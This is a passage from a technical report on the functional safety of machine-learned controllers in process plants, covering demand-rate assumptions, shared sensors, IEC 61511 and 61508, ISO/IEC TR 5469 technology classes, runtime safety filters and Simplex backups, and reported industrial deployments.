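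The most defensible approach is probably to assume a pessimistic excursion rate, design the trip for it, and then count the excursions that occur. The IEC already expects plants to review the demand rate on the SIS periodically and to adjust the SIL if demands are more frequent than assumed. Counting can expose a bad assumption quickly. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more excursions in the first year would be about 1 in 200, so a plant that saw two should stop relying on that figure. The plant should count every excursion, including those the operator caught, because the trip's log won't record most of them.

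Counting is much better for identifying a bad controller than for proving that a controller is good. It also depends on the protection layers working while the evidence accumulates.

### Shared sensors and correlated errors

In the LOPA table, the alarm fails one time in ten whatever caused the excursion. That is wrong if the alarm and the learned controller use the same pressure transmitter. Suppose one in ten of the controller's excursions happens because that transmitter reads low. The alarm is useless in those cases, and the sum becomes:

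(0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.01 × 1) = 0.0019 ruptures a year without a trip

One shared instrument causes only a tenth of the excursions but nearly doubles the risk, so the trip now needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.0016 instead of 0.003.

If the trip also uses the transmitter, only the relief valve protects the column in those cases. The column would rupture 0.001 times a year from this cause alone, more than 300 times the target. Better trip logic or a better shut-off valve would not lower that rate.

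Letting the control system use the trip's sensors can be harmless, or even helpful. If the trip has three transmitters of its own, IEC allows them to feed the control system too, through isolators that stop a fault from travelling back to the trip. A controller that uses the middle of the three readings will ignore one bad instrument and should cause fewer demands on the trip.

Correlated errors are harder to find because the equipment may be separate. In an example from Kenexis, two flow transmitters with separate connections to a pipe can still plug at the same time because the same dirty fluid runs past both. Shared training data can have a similar effect. If engineers train the controller and a model-based alarm on the same five years of records, which don't include the heavier feed, both may underestimate the pressure on the same day, even if they run on different computers from different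 manufacturers.

A learned controller can also weaken the other layers in ways that the multiplication leaves out:

- **The operator.** The PFD of 0.1 assumes someone who is trained and has enough time to respond. An operator who used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes knew the column well. After three years of watching a model do it, the same person may respond more slowly.
- **The relief valve.** Conventional loops usually fail one at a time, and designers may size a relief valve accordingly. A learned controller that sets both the steam and the cooling water could get both wrong at once and produce more vapour than the valve can release.
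- **The trip.** Technicians sometimes bypass a trip for maintenance or testing. If the plant also runs unusually at those times, a model trained on normal operation is more likely to make a mistake just when the trip is unavailable.

IEC 61511 requires engineers to assess dependencies between protection layers, and IEC recommends a fault tree where the layers' failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. It can include a shared cause, but engineers still need a probability for that cause. Nobody has a good way to estimate this probability when the cause is a gap in the training data that two models share. Using a conventional alarm with its own transmitter avoids the problem.

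### How the standard gains legal force

IEC 61511 matters legally because regulators use it to judge whether a company has done enough, though it is not a law. IEC states that an authority's own process safety requirements take precedence over the standard.

In the EU, the Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU) covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and must be able to prove it to the authority. Sites with the largest quantities must also submit a safety report. The Directive requires the operator's safety management system to take account of best practice in monitoring and control, but it does not name IEC 61511. An operator that ignored the standard would still have to explain why its own method was as good.

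The link between regulation and the standard is more direct in the United States. The process safety management rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA has confirmed in letters of interpretation that it accepts the American version of IEC 61511 as such a practice for safety instrumented systems. The rule applies to processes with listed chemicals or large amounts of flammable material, so it would cover many distillation columns.

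British law sets goals. Regulations on major accident hazards carry the Seveso rules into British law, separately from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains that the Act applies whatever technology an employer uses, and that employers must reduce risks from AI "so far as is reasonably practicable". Meeting a numerical target may therefore not be enough. If a cheap second alarm could halve the remaining risk at the plant in Example A, HSE could reasonably expect the operator to fit one, even though the trip already achieves the required PFD.

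According to IET, UK authorities normally expect companies to follow standards for established technology and accept an argument from first principles where no standard exists. They recommend caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large. In Example A, the trip is conventional, so its designers can follow IEC 61511 throughout. But the demand rate they design it for depends on the learned controller, so the plant has to justify that rate from first principles.

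### Official guidance on AI in plants

Safety regulators have so far said little that would help an analyst choose the number. According to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), HSE set out its approach to AI in January 2026 and treats AI as covered by existing health and safety law. HSE has since listed new guidance on how that law applies to AI among its priorities for 2026/27. It has also examined AI in process safety at major hazard sites, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute, and plans research on how relying on AI affects human performance in these industries. That research could improve the estimate for the alarm and operator, which is currently the same for conventional and learned controllers.

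*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey by HSE's scientists, collected 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors, including equipment and process control. The risks companies reported included over-reliance on AI and loss of workers' skills. The survey recruited many respondents through LinkedIn and relied on their own descriptions, so it shows what kinds of use exist but cannot be used to estimate failure rates.

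The most detailed official advice comes from cybersecurity agencies. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and is written for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it would suit any process plant.

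Its firmest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The wording leaves it unclear how far this applies to other kinds of model. The agencies also doubt whether AI systems can meet the strict safety standards in these environments, and they note that most international standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial control. None of this rules out Example A, where a conventional trip makes the safety decision.

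CISA also wants operators to update their existing functional safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail. In a LOPA, that would mean listing failure of the learned controller as its own initiating event instead of including it under "control loop failure". The guidance contains no failure rates for that event.

The advice on human oversight is harder to apply. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. ENEOS Materials adopted its controller so that operators would no longer have to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, and asking them to approve each move would remove much of the benefit. For controllers that act this often, it is more practical to follow the agencies' other recommendation and set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns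 to conventional automation or manual control. The plant then needs a conventional controller ready to take over and operators who still know how to run the column.

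## Assessing learned software under IEC 61508

Engineers use layer of protection analysis to determine the SIL that a safety function needs, then follow IEC 61508 to develop software that meets it. This applies in process plants too, because IEC 61511 requires anyone who develops new embedded software for a safety device to follow IEC 61508. The steam controller in Example A is outside these requirements as long as the trip is separate. The camera system in Example B must meet them if its maker wants to claim SIL 2, because a trained model controls when the arm stops.

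### Systematic capability

IEC 61508 assigns no failure probability to software because systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. Under the 2025 draft of Part 1, a manufacturer may still treat the numerical target as achieved if it has met all the standard's requirements. The camera system's manufacturer therefore has to show that its staff did the work the standard prescribes for software.

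This work gives the software a *systematic capability*, graded from SC 1 to SC 4. SC 2 means that the developers avoided design mistakes carefully enough for the software to be used in a SIL 2 function, provided that whoever installs it follows its safety manual. Only a complete safety function can have a SIL. IEC notes in the draft that applying the standard to one part does not give that part a final SIL, so a vendor that advertises a "SIL 2 neural network" is misusing the term.

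Developers choose their techniques from tables that list each technique, for each safety integrity level, as highly recommended, recommended, neither recommended nor discouraged, or not recommended. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

According to IEC, these requirements rest on industry experience and judgement. That experience is considerable, but it comes from programs that people wrote. Assessors accept careful specification, review and testing in place of a measured failure rate because they have seen this work reduce mistakes in those programs. They have much less experience with trained networks in safety functions.

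### The software lifecycle in Example B

Part 3 of the standard sets out a software lifecycle that runs from a written specification to validation of the finished system. The table compares the pressure trip in Example A with the camera system's network.

| Step | Pressure trip | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Limit, logic and response time | Required result, then requirements for data |
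| Architecture | Inputs, voting and output | Much the same, with the network as one component |
| Module design | A requirement for each module | No counterpart inside the network |
| Code review | Every line or block | The program, but not the parameters |
| Module testing | Structural coverage | Full coverage, which means very little |
| Validation | Pass or fail for each requirement | Error rate on a test set |
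| Tools | Compiler and test tools | The same, plus the training program |

The maker can specify the required result, such as stopping the arm within 0.3 seconds, but its more detailed requirements have to describe the training data. It might ask for 5,000 images of kneeling workers, with a tenth taken in poor light and a tenth showing workers partly hidden by pallets. A reviewer can compare that list with the hazard analysis and find omissions, such as workers lying under a conveyor. But a model trained on all 5,000 images can still miss a kneeling worker, so meeting the data requirements does not guarantee the required result.

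The architecture phase causes less trouble because developers can design the components around the network in the usual way. These components fetch the image, scale it, compare the network's score with a threshold and switch the safety output. The third edition (IEC, 2026) moves the analysis of software failures into this phase, so developers must consider early what happens if each component goes wrong. The network may give a wrong score at any moment with no sign of a fault, which is a good reason to put something simpler around it.

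Module design has no real counterpart inside the network. Developers of conventional software split a program into modules small enough to understand, give each one a requirement and test it alone. A network has layers, but engineers cannot specify in advance what each one must do. Researchers can sometimes work out after training what parts of a network respond to, for example by visualising its layers. This describes what those parts do rather than what they must do, and the next trained version may work differently.

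Code review covers the program that runs the network but doesn't help assess the network's parameters. Reading ten million parameters at one per second, eight hours a day, would take a reviewer about 350 working days and would not show whether the network detects kneeling workers.

Structural coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed, is more misleading because the network does well on it. For a pressure trip, coverage is informative because it shows whether any test has executed the line that closes the valve. The 2010 edition highly recommends full statement coverage from SIL 2 upwards and full branch coverage from SIL 3. But a typical image network does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one photograph of an empty floor can execute nearly every statement. The maker could report almost complete coverage without having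 tested the system on any images of people.

Testers can validate the network by running it on images that the developers did not use for training. The result is an error rate, such as eight missed people in 10,000 images. The developers can't fix those misses by correcting a faulty line of code, as they could if the trip failed a test. They can retrain the network on similar images, but the new version may miss people whom the old one detected.

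The rules on tools apply fairly well to learned software. IEC (2010) sets requirements for support tools, such as language translators and test tools, and sorts them by whether a faulty tool could introduce a mistake into the running program, only hide one, or do neither. A program that trains a model belongs in the strictest class, alongside compilers, because its output becomes part of the running system.

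The third edition has a new annex on these tools, and the IEC draft of Part 4 defines two ways of checking what a tool produces. Direct verification does not depend on any other tool, as when an engineer reads the generated code. Indirect verification relies on another tool, or on tests run once the output is part of the system. Only indirect verification is practical for a large network's parameters.

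Some tools that developers use after training are easier to check. A conversion program, for example, adapts the trained network to a particular processor and may round its parameters so that the network runs faster. Developers can check the program by running the original and converted networks on the same images and comparing their scores.

A manufacturer might also try to treat the parameters as configuration data. The standard has guidance for systems in which a general program reads its task from data, such as a railway signalling program that reads a table of local tracks and signals. An engineer can check that table against the station plan, but a network's parameters have no equivalent reference. The IEC draft of Part 3 distinguishes fixed, limited and open functionality in such systems. A network would presumably count as open, since different parameters would make the same program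 do a different task, such as detecting forklifts.

### Artificial intelligence in the 2010 tables

The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence in its table of software architecture techniques, which includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration". The table makes no recommendation for or against either technique at SIL 1 and lists both as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4.

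The first entry covers only AI that forecasts or corrects faults in a running system, which Part 7 describes in terms of rules derived from the specification. The table has no entry for a trained network that detects people. The entry's "not recommended" rating above SIL 1 is not a ban, since a developer can still try to convince the assessor to accept the technique.

In dynamic reconfiguration, a system rearranges itself after an internal fault, for instance by moving a task from a broken processor to a working one. This is not learning either, but it is probably discouraged because testers cannot easily check every arrangement the system might adopt, and that reason applies even more strongly to a model that changes its own parameters. An assessor could reasonably cite this entry when refusing to allow continuing learning in a SIL 2 function.

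The lack of an entry for trained networks gives assessors a lot of discretion. One assessor might accept the camera system's statement coverage as evidence for SC 2 because the table specifies it, while another might reject the same evidence as meaningless.

### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, was written to fill this gap. The full text is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which adopts it unchanged. It offers guidance, not requirements, and it has two scales. The first places AI technology in one of three classes:

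- **Class I:** developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards do not work, and nobody knows of other methods that would be sufficient.

A single component can contain elements from different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be class II or III.

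A machine-learned model may still belong to class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training, because they could then treat it like any other engineering formula. A controller with six fitted coefficients could qualify. However, the technical report warns that even decision trees, which are known for being easy to read, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

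Class II is harder to separate from class III, because a detector is in class II if somebody can find methods that make it safe enough. The manufacturer therefore has to solve most of the problem before being sure of the class. The same type of network might also be class II in a tunnel with fixed lighting and class III in an outdoor yard.

The second scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does. The examples on the right apply the levels to the column and the robot.

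| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The network that stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model that reports dirty camera lenses |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that writes the logic of a pressure trip |
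| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The learned steam controller |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | An isolated model that forecasts steam prices |

At levels A1 to C, class I technology can follow existing standards, class II needs additional requirements, and class III has no known route. At level D, existing methods are enough for all three classes. The technical report also allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D; at levels A1 to C, learning must take place offline during development.

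For class II, developers work through three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it, and processing new inputs. At each stage they choose desirable properties, find methods for achieving them, and set acceptance criteria. For the data stage of Example B, they might choose completeness as the property, count images by posture and lighting as the method, and set a criterion of at least 500 images of every combination. Developers choose the properties case by case, so the maker would have to propose the figure of 500 and convince the assessor that it is enough. The acceptance criteria must also fit a general principle of tolerable risk, such as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

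### Placing Examples A and B

**Example B** is at level A1, because the network's decision stops the arm without anyone's approval. The network is class II at best, but the rest of the camera software is class I, so the maker can assess most of the code in the usual way and concentrate its extra work on the model and its data.

Example A is at level C because the steam controller can raise or lower the demand rate on a safety system, which is the technical report's example of that level. Many engineers would probably choose level D, since a separate trip protects the column.

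The difference matters if the plant operator wants the controller to keep learning, because only level D allows this. To reach level D, the operator would need to show that "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" prevent the controller from affecting the safety function. Fixed limits on the steam flow could help show this. The operator could also design the trip for the highest demand rate that the controller could cause.

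A strict reading of level C would leave no accepted route for an ordinary steam controller in class III, even one backed by an excellent trip. IEC 61511 allows such a controller as long as engineers don't assume too low a failure rate for it. A plant that has to choose should follow IEC 61511, since TR 5469 only offers guidance. TR 5469's classification is still a useful warning that separate wiring does not make the controller irrelevant to safety.

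The soft sensor that estimates a reactor's hottest temperature for a trip is also at level A1, because the trip acts on the estimate automatically. It may be much easier to assess than the camera system. If the estimate comes from a short formula based on known heat transfer, engineers can check each coefficient against the physics and treat the sensor as class I. A neural network that makes the same estimate would probably be class II or III.

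### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring the three classes into the standard as "software technology classes". IEC listed them among the new definitions in its draft of Part 4 in February 2025. Under the draft scope of Part 1, the standard by itself applies to class I software, but it applies to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification. The scope does not mention class III software.

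A note in the IEC draft adds that SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. This is sensible, because a processor fails at the same rate whether it is running a pressure trip or a neural network. But a customer who runs a class III network on a processor correctly advertised as suitable for SIL 3 could mistake the processor's certificate for evidence that the network detects people.

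The draft scope of Part 3 is worded differently. It applies the software requirements to class I, then adds "software technology class II and III" without making TS 22440 a condition. A note refers to TS 22440 only for further details.

Taken literally, this would include class III software in Part 3. That would not help a manufacturer much, because class III is by definition software for which nobody knows sufficient methods. The manufacturer would face requirements it could not meet, so it would not get a certificate.

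The wording may be an editing mistake. The phrase about classes II and III has no verb, and the drafts give different clause numbers for the definitions. Part 1 refers to clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4 and Part 3 to clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16, but the draft of Part 4 uses 3.2.17 for direct verification. If the two scopes still differ in the published edition, Part 1 should probably prevail, because Part 3 covers only software in safety systems within the scope of Parts 1 and 2.

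The published edition could settle this, but IEC still listed it as in development after the November vote. IEC had registered the final draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions, in June. According to the IEC summary of Part 1, the scope still includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, so the classes probably remain. The summary does not repeat the 2025 wording on classes II and III, and that wording may have changed.

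The new edition is unlikely to contain a method for assessing neural networks. The Part 1 summary mentions new requirements on human factors and security in the hazard and risk analysis, along with references to external guidance. AI does not appear in the list of ten main changes to Part 3 or in the IEC (2026) list for Part 7, which describes the techniques.

Some of the general changes will still affect learned components. IEC has added requirements on regression testing, which checks that a new version still does what the old one did. It has also extended the rules from a 2016 specification on reusing existing software to cover SC 3 and SC 4. Reuse is relevant because many developers start with a network that someone else has trained on general images. The maker of Example B may know little about those images, and good performance in classifying them is no evidence that the network can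 detect a worker behind a pallet.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The route for class II software depends on TS 22440, which has three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, states that developers should use them together with the applicable functional safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples of application. All three cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool.

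A joint working group is writing the specification. According to BSI, it brings together the ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence and the IEC committee responsible for functional safety. This arrangement is sensible because it combines knowledge of how trained models fail with knowledge of what an assessor needs to see.

ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as new projects on 6 May 2024. Part 3 later reached the committee draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC record. The latest stage of Part 1 matters most to manufacturers because only that part contains requirements. They should check its stage in the ISO catalogue before planning a certification around it.

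If IEC publishes the third edition early in 2027 with the draft scope unchanged, and Part 1 of TS 22440 is not ready, the standard will apply to class II software only in combination with requirements that are not yet final. An assessor could work from a draft, but the maker of the camera system might have to repeat some of the work when the final version came out.

TS 22440 will not by itself give a presumption of conformity under EU law. Myklebust and colleagues outline the progression from the technical report through the technical specification to a harmonised European standard. They expect certification bodies to "require" the earlier documents in practice well before that standard exists, and they recommend agreeing on a relevant subset for each product.

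### Whether the existing principles are enough

Engineers who want to adapt the existing standard have a reasonable case. Most of the code in a learned component is ordinary software, and IEC describes the framework as robust enough to cater for future developments. Part 3 also has an annex on the properties that software work should achieve, such as completeness and correctness. A developer can use it to justify a different technique that achieves the same property. For example, checking the training images for missing postures could partly replace a review of a detailed specification.

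TR 5469 supports this approach. One annex examines how Part 3 applies to the elements of an AI system, and another section covers applying failure mode and effects analysis to offline training. Manufacturers already use this method to study production processes, asking at each step what could go wrong and what would follow. Applied to Example B, it might show that two people had labelled half-hidden workers differently, or that images of the same worker were in both the training set and the test set.

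Supporters of adaptation can also point out that evidence from the development process has always been indirect. Assessors accept code reviews, for example, even though nobody derives a failure rate from them.

The case for a different kind of argument is that careful development cannot remove all of a neural network's errors. A pressure trip has no systematic errors if its specification is right and its program follows the specification, and good work brings developers closer to that state. A network that detects people will still miss some of them, even if its developers follow every procedure, use qualified tools and collect their images with great care.

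Two teams might therefore follow equally good procedures, yet one team's network might miss a person once in every 1,000 entries and the other's once in every 100,000. An assessor who looked only at the procedures would give both networks the same systematic capability. Neither would be good enough for Example B, where SIL 2 allows about one miss in 500,000 entries.

This view also has some official support. The text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards describes operation in complex, incompletely defined environments as a source of "a new type of uncertainty" beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments. It also refers to ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard that deals with performance limitations, where a system causes harm without any fault because it is not good enough at its task. A network that fails to detect a kneeling worker fits this description.

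Myklebust and colleagues call IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated" and suggest a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues that the system is safe. The topics they list include acceptance criteria, data, training and "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

The second case is stronger on the main point, because a maker cannot show that a detector is good enough without measuring how often it fails. The lifecycle is still necessary, because a measured error rate is of little use if the labels are wrong, the test images have leaked into the training set or the installed version differs from the tested one. The controls in IEC 61508 are good at preventing such mistakes.

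The main disagreement is over what an assessor should do when the procedures are excellent but the measured evidence falls short of the SIL target. Someone who wants to adapt the standard might still grant SC 2, since assessors have never required a measured failure rate for conventional software, while someone who wants a new kind of argument would refuse. The maker of Example B should find out which view its assessor takes before development begins, because collecting enough independent test images may take longer than any other part of the project.

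## Limiting a learned controller with conventional logic

The maker of the camera system in Example B has to show that its network detects people reliably enough. The operator of the column in Example A can avoid most of that work by putting ordinary code between the learned controller and the steam valve. The code checks each command and reduces or replaces any that could be dangerous. Engineers can then concentrate on this short, readable piece of code and assume that the model might output anything. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this kind of enforcement as a practical complement to testing and verification, especially when nobody can verify the whole learned system.

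A small tank shows how the main designs differ. It has a floor area of 2 m² and a maximum level of 3 m. Liquid flows out at 0.1 m³ per minute, and a learned controller sets the inflow.

### Fixed limits

The simplest logic clips the command to a fixed range. In Example A, it might never let the steam valve open beyond 60%. This works well if the plant can tolerate the worst command in the range indefinitely. The engineers would have to show that the condenser can handle all the vapour a 60% opening produces, even on the hottest day of the year with fouled tubes. A mechanical stop on the valve would do the same job without software.

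A fixed limit on the inflow works badly for the tank because the safe inflow depends on the level. A limit of 0.1 m³ per minute keeps the level from ever rising, which prevents overflow but also makes it impossible to refill the tank. With a limit of 0.4 m³ per minute, up to 0.3 m³ more enters than leaves each minute, and the level can rise by 0.15 m a minute. A tank already at 2.7 m could then be full in two minutes.

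Engineers can also limit how fast a command changes. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for hotel cooling valves that learns every night from the building's own data. A fixed rule lets each valve command move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. This gives people and other safeguards time to react, but by itself it doesn't restrict where the valve ends up, so ten bad commands in a row could still take a valve from closed to fully open in about 50 minutes.

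In a more cautious arrangement, a conventional loop controls the valve and the model can change only the setpoint, for example between 78 and 82 °C. Engineers need to show that the conventional loop is safe at every setpoint in that range, which is a familiar task. However, the model may save little energy if the range is narrow.

### Switching to a backup controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a simple controller takes over completely when the plant gets too close to danger. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the plant. Engineers originally used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software on running systems. It suits learned controllers because the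 monitor does not depend on how the high-performance controller works.

The switching rule is the hard part, and engineers have to design it for each system. The monitor must switch while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose the tank's inlet can deliver 0.7 m³ per minute, which raises the level by 0.3 m a minute, and the backup controller takes a minute to close the inlet. The monitor should then switch at 2.7 m or below. If it waited until 2.9 m, the tank would overflow at full inflow even though the backup controller worked as designed.

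The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it returned control to the model as soon as the level fell below 2.7 m, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes. Waiting until the level had dropped to, say, 2.4 m would prevent this.

A single level is enough to describe the danger in a tank. For a column or a mobile robot, engineers have to work out all the combinations of conditions from which the backup controller can recover, called its region of attraction. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that how accurately engineers estimate this region determines how much freedom the learned controller gets. If they can certify only a small part of the true region, the monitor will switch to the backup too early and the plant will lose much of the benefit of the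 learned controller. Their design for mobile robots chooses among several backup controllers and calculates the region for the current conditions while the robot is running. It kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

The main controller still needs a backup even if it has been formally proven safe. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that a verified controller designed to minimise cost may still behave unsafely if the real system differs from the model used in the proof. A backup designed only for safety can keep larger safety margins.

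### Filters that make the smallest safe correction

A *safety filter* leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its command only as much as safety requires. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) gives the usual formulation. Among all the commands *u* that satisfy a safety condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the learned controller's command:

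minimise (u − u_learned)², subject to the safety condition

The safety condition often comes from a *control barrier function*, which is a measure of the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the plant is inside its limits and zero at the boundary. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) explains the method as a limit on how fast safety may decay. For the tank, the margin *m* is the distance between the present level *L* and the maximum level, and the condition is:

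m = L_max − L

dm/dt ≥ −γ · m

The gain γ sets how quickly the margin is allowed to shrink. The allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller, and is zero once the margin reaches zero.

To turn this into a limit on the inflow, engineers need a model of the tank. The level changes according to the difference between inflow and outflow, divided by the area *A*:

dL/dt = (q_in − q_out) / A

The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the level rises, so the safety condition becomes:

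(q_in − q_out) / A ≤ γ · (L_max − L)

q_in ≤ q_out + A · γ · (L_max − L)

With the level at 2.7 m and a gain of 0.5 per minute, the permitted inflow is:

0.1 + 2 × 0.5 × (3 − 2.7) = 0.4 m³ per minute

The filter passes on a command of 0.25 from the learned controller unchanged but reduces a command of 0.6 to 0.4. The limit tightens as the tank fills, to 0.2 at a level of 2.9 m and to 0.1 at 3 m, where inflow equals outflow. Even if the controller keeps its command at the maximum, the margin below 3 m shrinks from 30 cm to 11 cm after two minutes and to about 2.5 cm after five, and in theory never reaches zero.

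Real plants need more complicated models. For a data centre, *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) suggests using a thermodynamic model as the safety layer around a learned cooling controller.

A *predictive safety filter* looks further ahead. At each step, it searches for a sequence of future commands that starts as close as possible to the learned controller's command, stays within every limit, and ends in a state that a known controller can keep safe. If it finds none, it continues with the last sequence it found. The method comes from a 2021 *Automatica* article cited in *When are safety filters safe?* (2025). The filter can account for slow valves and interacting limits if the model includes them. But the computer must solve an optimisation problem within each step, and *Safe Controller Synthesis* notes that with one such online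 method, tracking errors can leave the problem without a solution.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) calls for industrial filters with predictable computing times and settings that engineers can understand, as well as a safety guarantee. Its filter has a single parameter that sets how early it intervenes. For very fast loops, the paper also offers a learned approximation, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version. A plant that installed only the approximation would be using one learned component to check another, without that guarantee.

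### Wrong measurements and slow valves

The filter's mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the tank, so it holds for the real tank only as long as the model matches it.

Suppose somebody closes a valve downstream, so that nothing leaves the tank, but the flow meter still reads 0.1 m³ per minute. At 3 m, the filter permits an inflow of 0.1 m³ per minute because it uses the meter's reading as the outflow, so the level keeps rising. If the learned controller uses all the inflow the filter permits, the level goes from 2.7 m to 3 m in less than three minutes and then approaches 3.1 m. The overshoot is the error in the measured outflow divided by *A* · γ, here 0.1 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.1 m. A level sensor that reads 10 cm too low would cause the same overshoot.

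Designers can protect against an incorrect outflow value by assuming the worst case, an outflow of zero. The permitted inflow at 2.7 m then falls from 0.4 to 0.3 m³ per minute. However, when liquid is leaving at 0.1 m³ per minute, the filter stops the level from rising above 2.9 m, so the plant can't use the top 10 cm of the tank.

The derivation also assumes that the valve responds at once. Suppose the inflow is 0.4 m³ per minute when the level reaches 2.7 m, and the valve can reduce it by only 0.05 each minute. In the six minutes the inflow takes to fall to 0.1, the tank gains 0.9 m³ and the level rises by 0.45 m to 3.15 m, even though the filter calculates the right limit throughout. With a gain of 0.25, the filter would start to reduce an inflow of 0.4 at 2.4 m, which leaves 0.6 m of tank, enough for the 0.45 m rise.

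The filter must also recalculate the limit often enough. If it did so only every five minutes, a constant inflow of 0.4 would fill the tank after two minutes.

Wabersich and colleagues' guarantee requires bounded disturbances. Someone at the plant therefore has to estimate how large the errors and delays could be, and the estimate needs evidence.

### Learned controllers in service

The table lists the main industrial cases. "Companies only" means that the figure comes from the firms that built or run the system.

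| Site | Period | Reported result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | First nine months of direct control, to 2018 | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Companies only |
| Yokkaichi distillation column, Japan | Since January 2022 | About 40% less steam than with manual control | Companies only |
| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Announced October 2025 | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Companies only, initial results |
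| A production data centre | Published in 2025 | 14–21% less energy | Researchers, second-hand |
| Hotel cooling, 104 units | 2026 | None yet, because the model does not control the valves | Researchers |

The Yokkaichi column is at the ENEOS Materials plant discussed earlier under failure rates, which belonged to JSR when the trial began. Yokogawa (2022) describes 18 months of work that ended with 35 days of continuous operation. After the simulator training, the team used past operating data to check what the model would have done, including during periods when problems had occurred. According to a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, operators then spent six months reviewing the model's recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand. The model set the valves itself only after this review period.

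Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted the model's commands, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (fixed logic that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active. Operators could switch the AI off, and staff had planned what to do if it malfunctioned.

The companies report that operators never took manual control and the plant made no substandard product during the 35 days, and that it has since run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The 40% saving applies to the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level. A safety engineer would most want to know how often the limits changed a command or an interlock acted, but neither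 of Yokogawa's announcements, from 2022 and 2023, gives those figures.

Yokogawa (2025) reports a more demanding case at the Fadhili plant, where several coordinated learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The company introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. It was still evaluating the results when it published them.

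Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, the learned control block runs in the same field controller as the ordinary loops. If so, a plant that also puts its limits in that controller could lose both the model and the limits in a single hardware fault.

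Google's data centre cooling system combines several of these designs. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how neural networks in the cloud predict the effects of possible actions every five minutes. The system discards low-confidence actions and picks the most efficient one that meets its safety constraints. The local control system checks the chosen action against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the AI violates a constraint, the system moves smoothly to a neutral state, and conventional rules can take over. Operators can also override the AI at any time.

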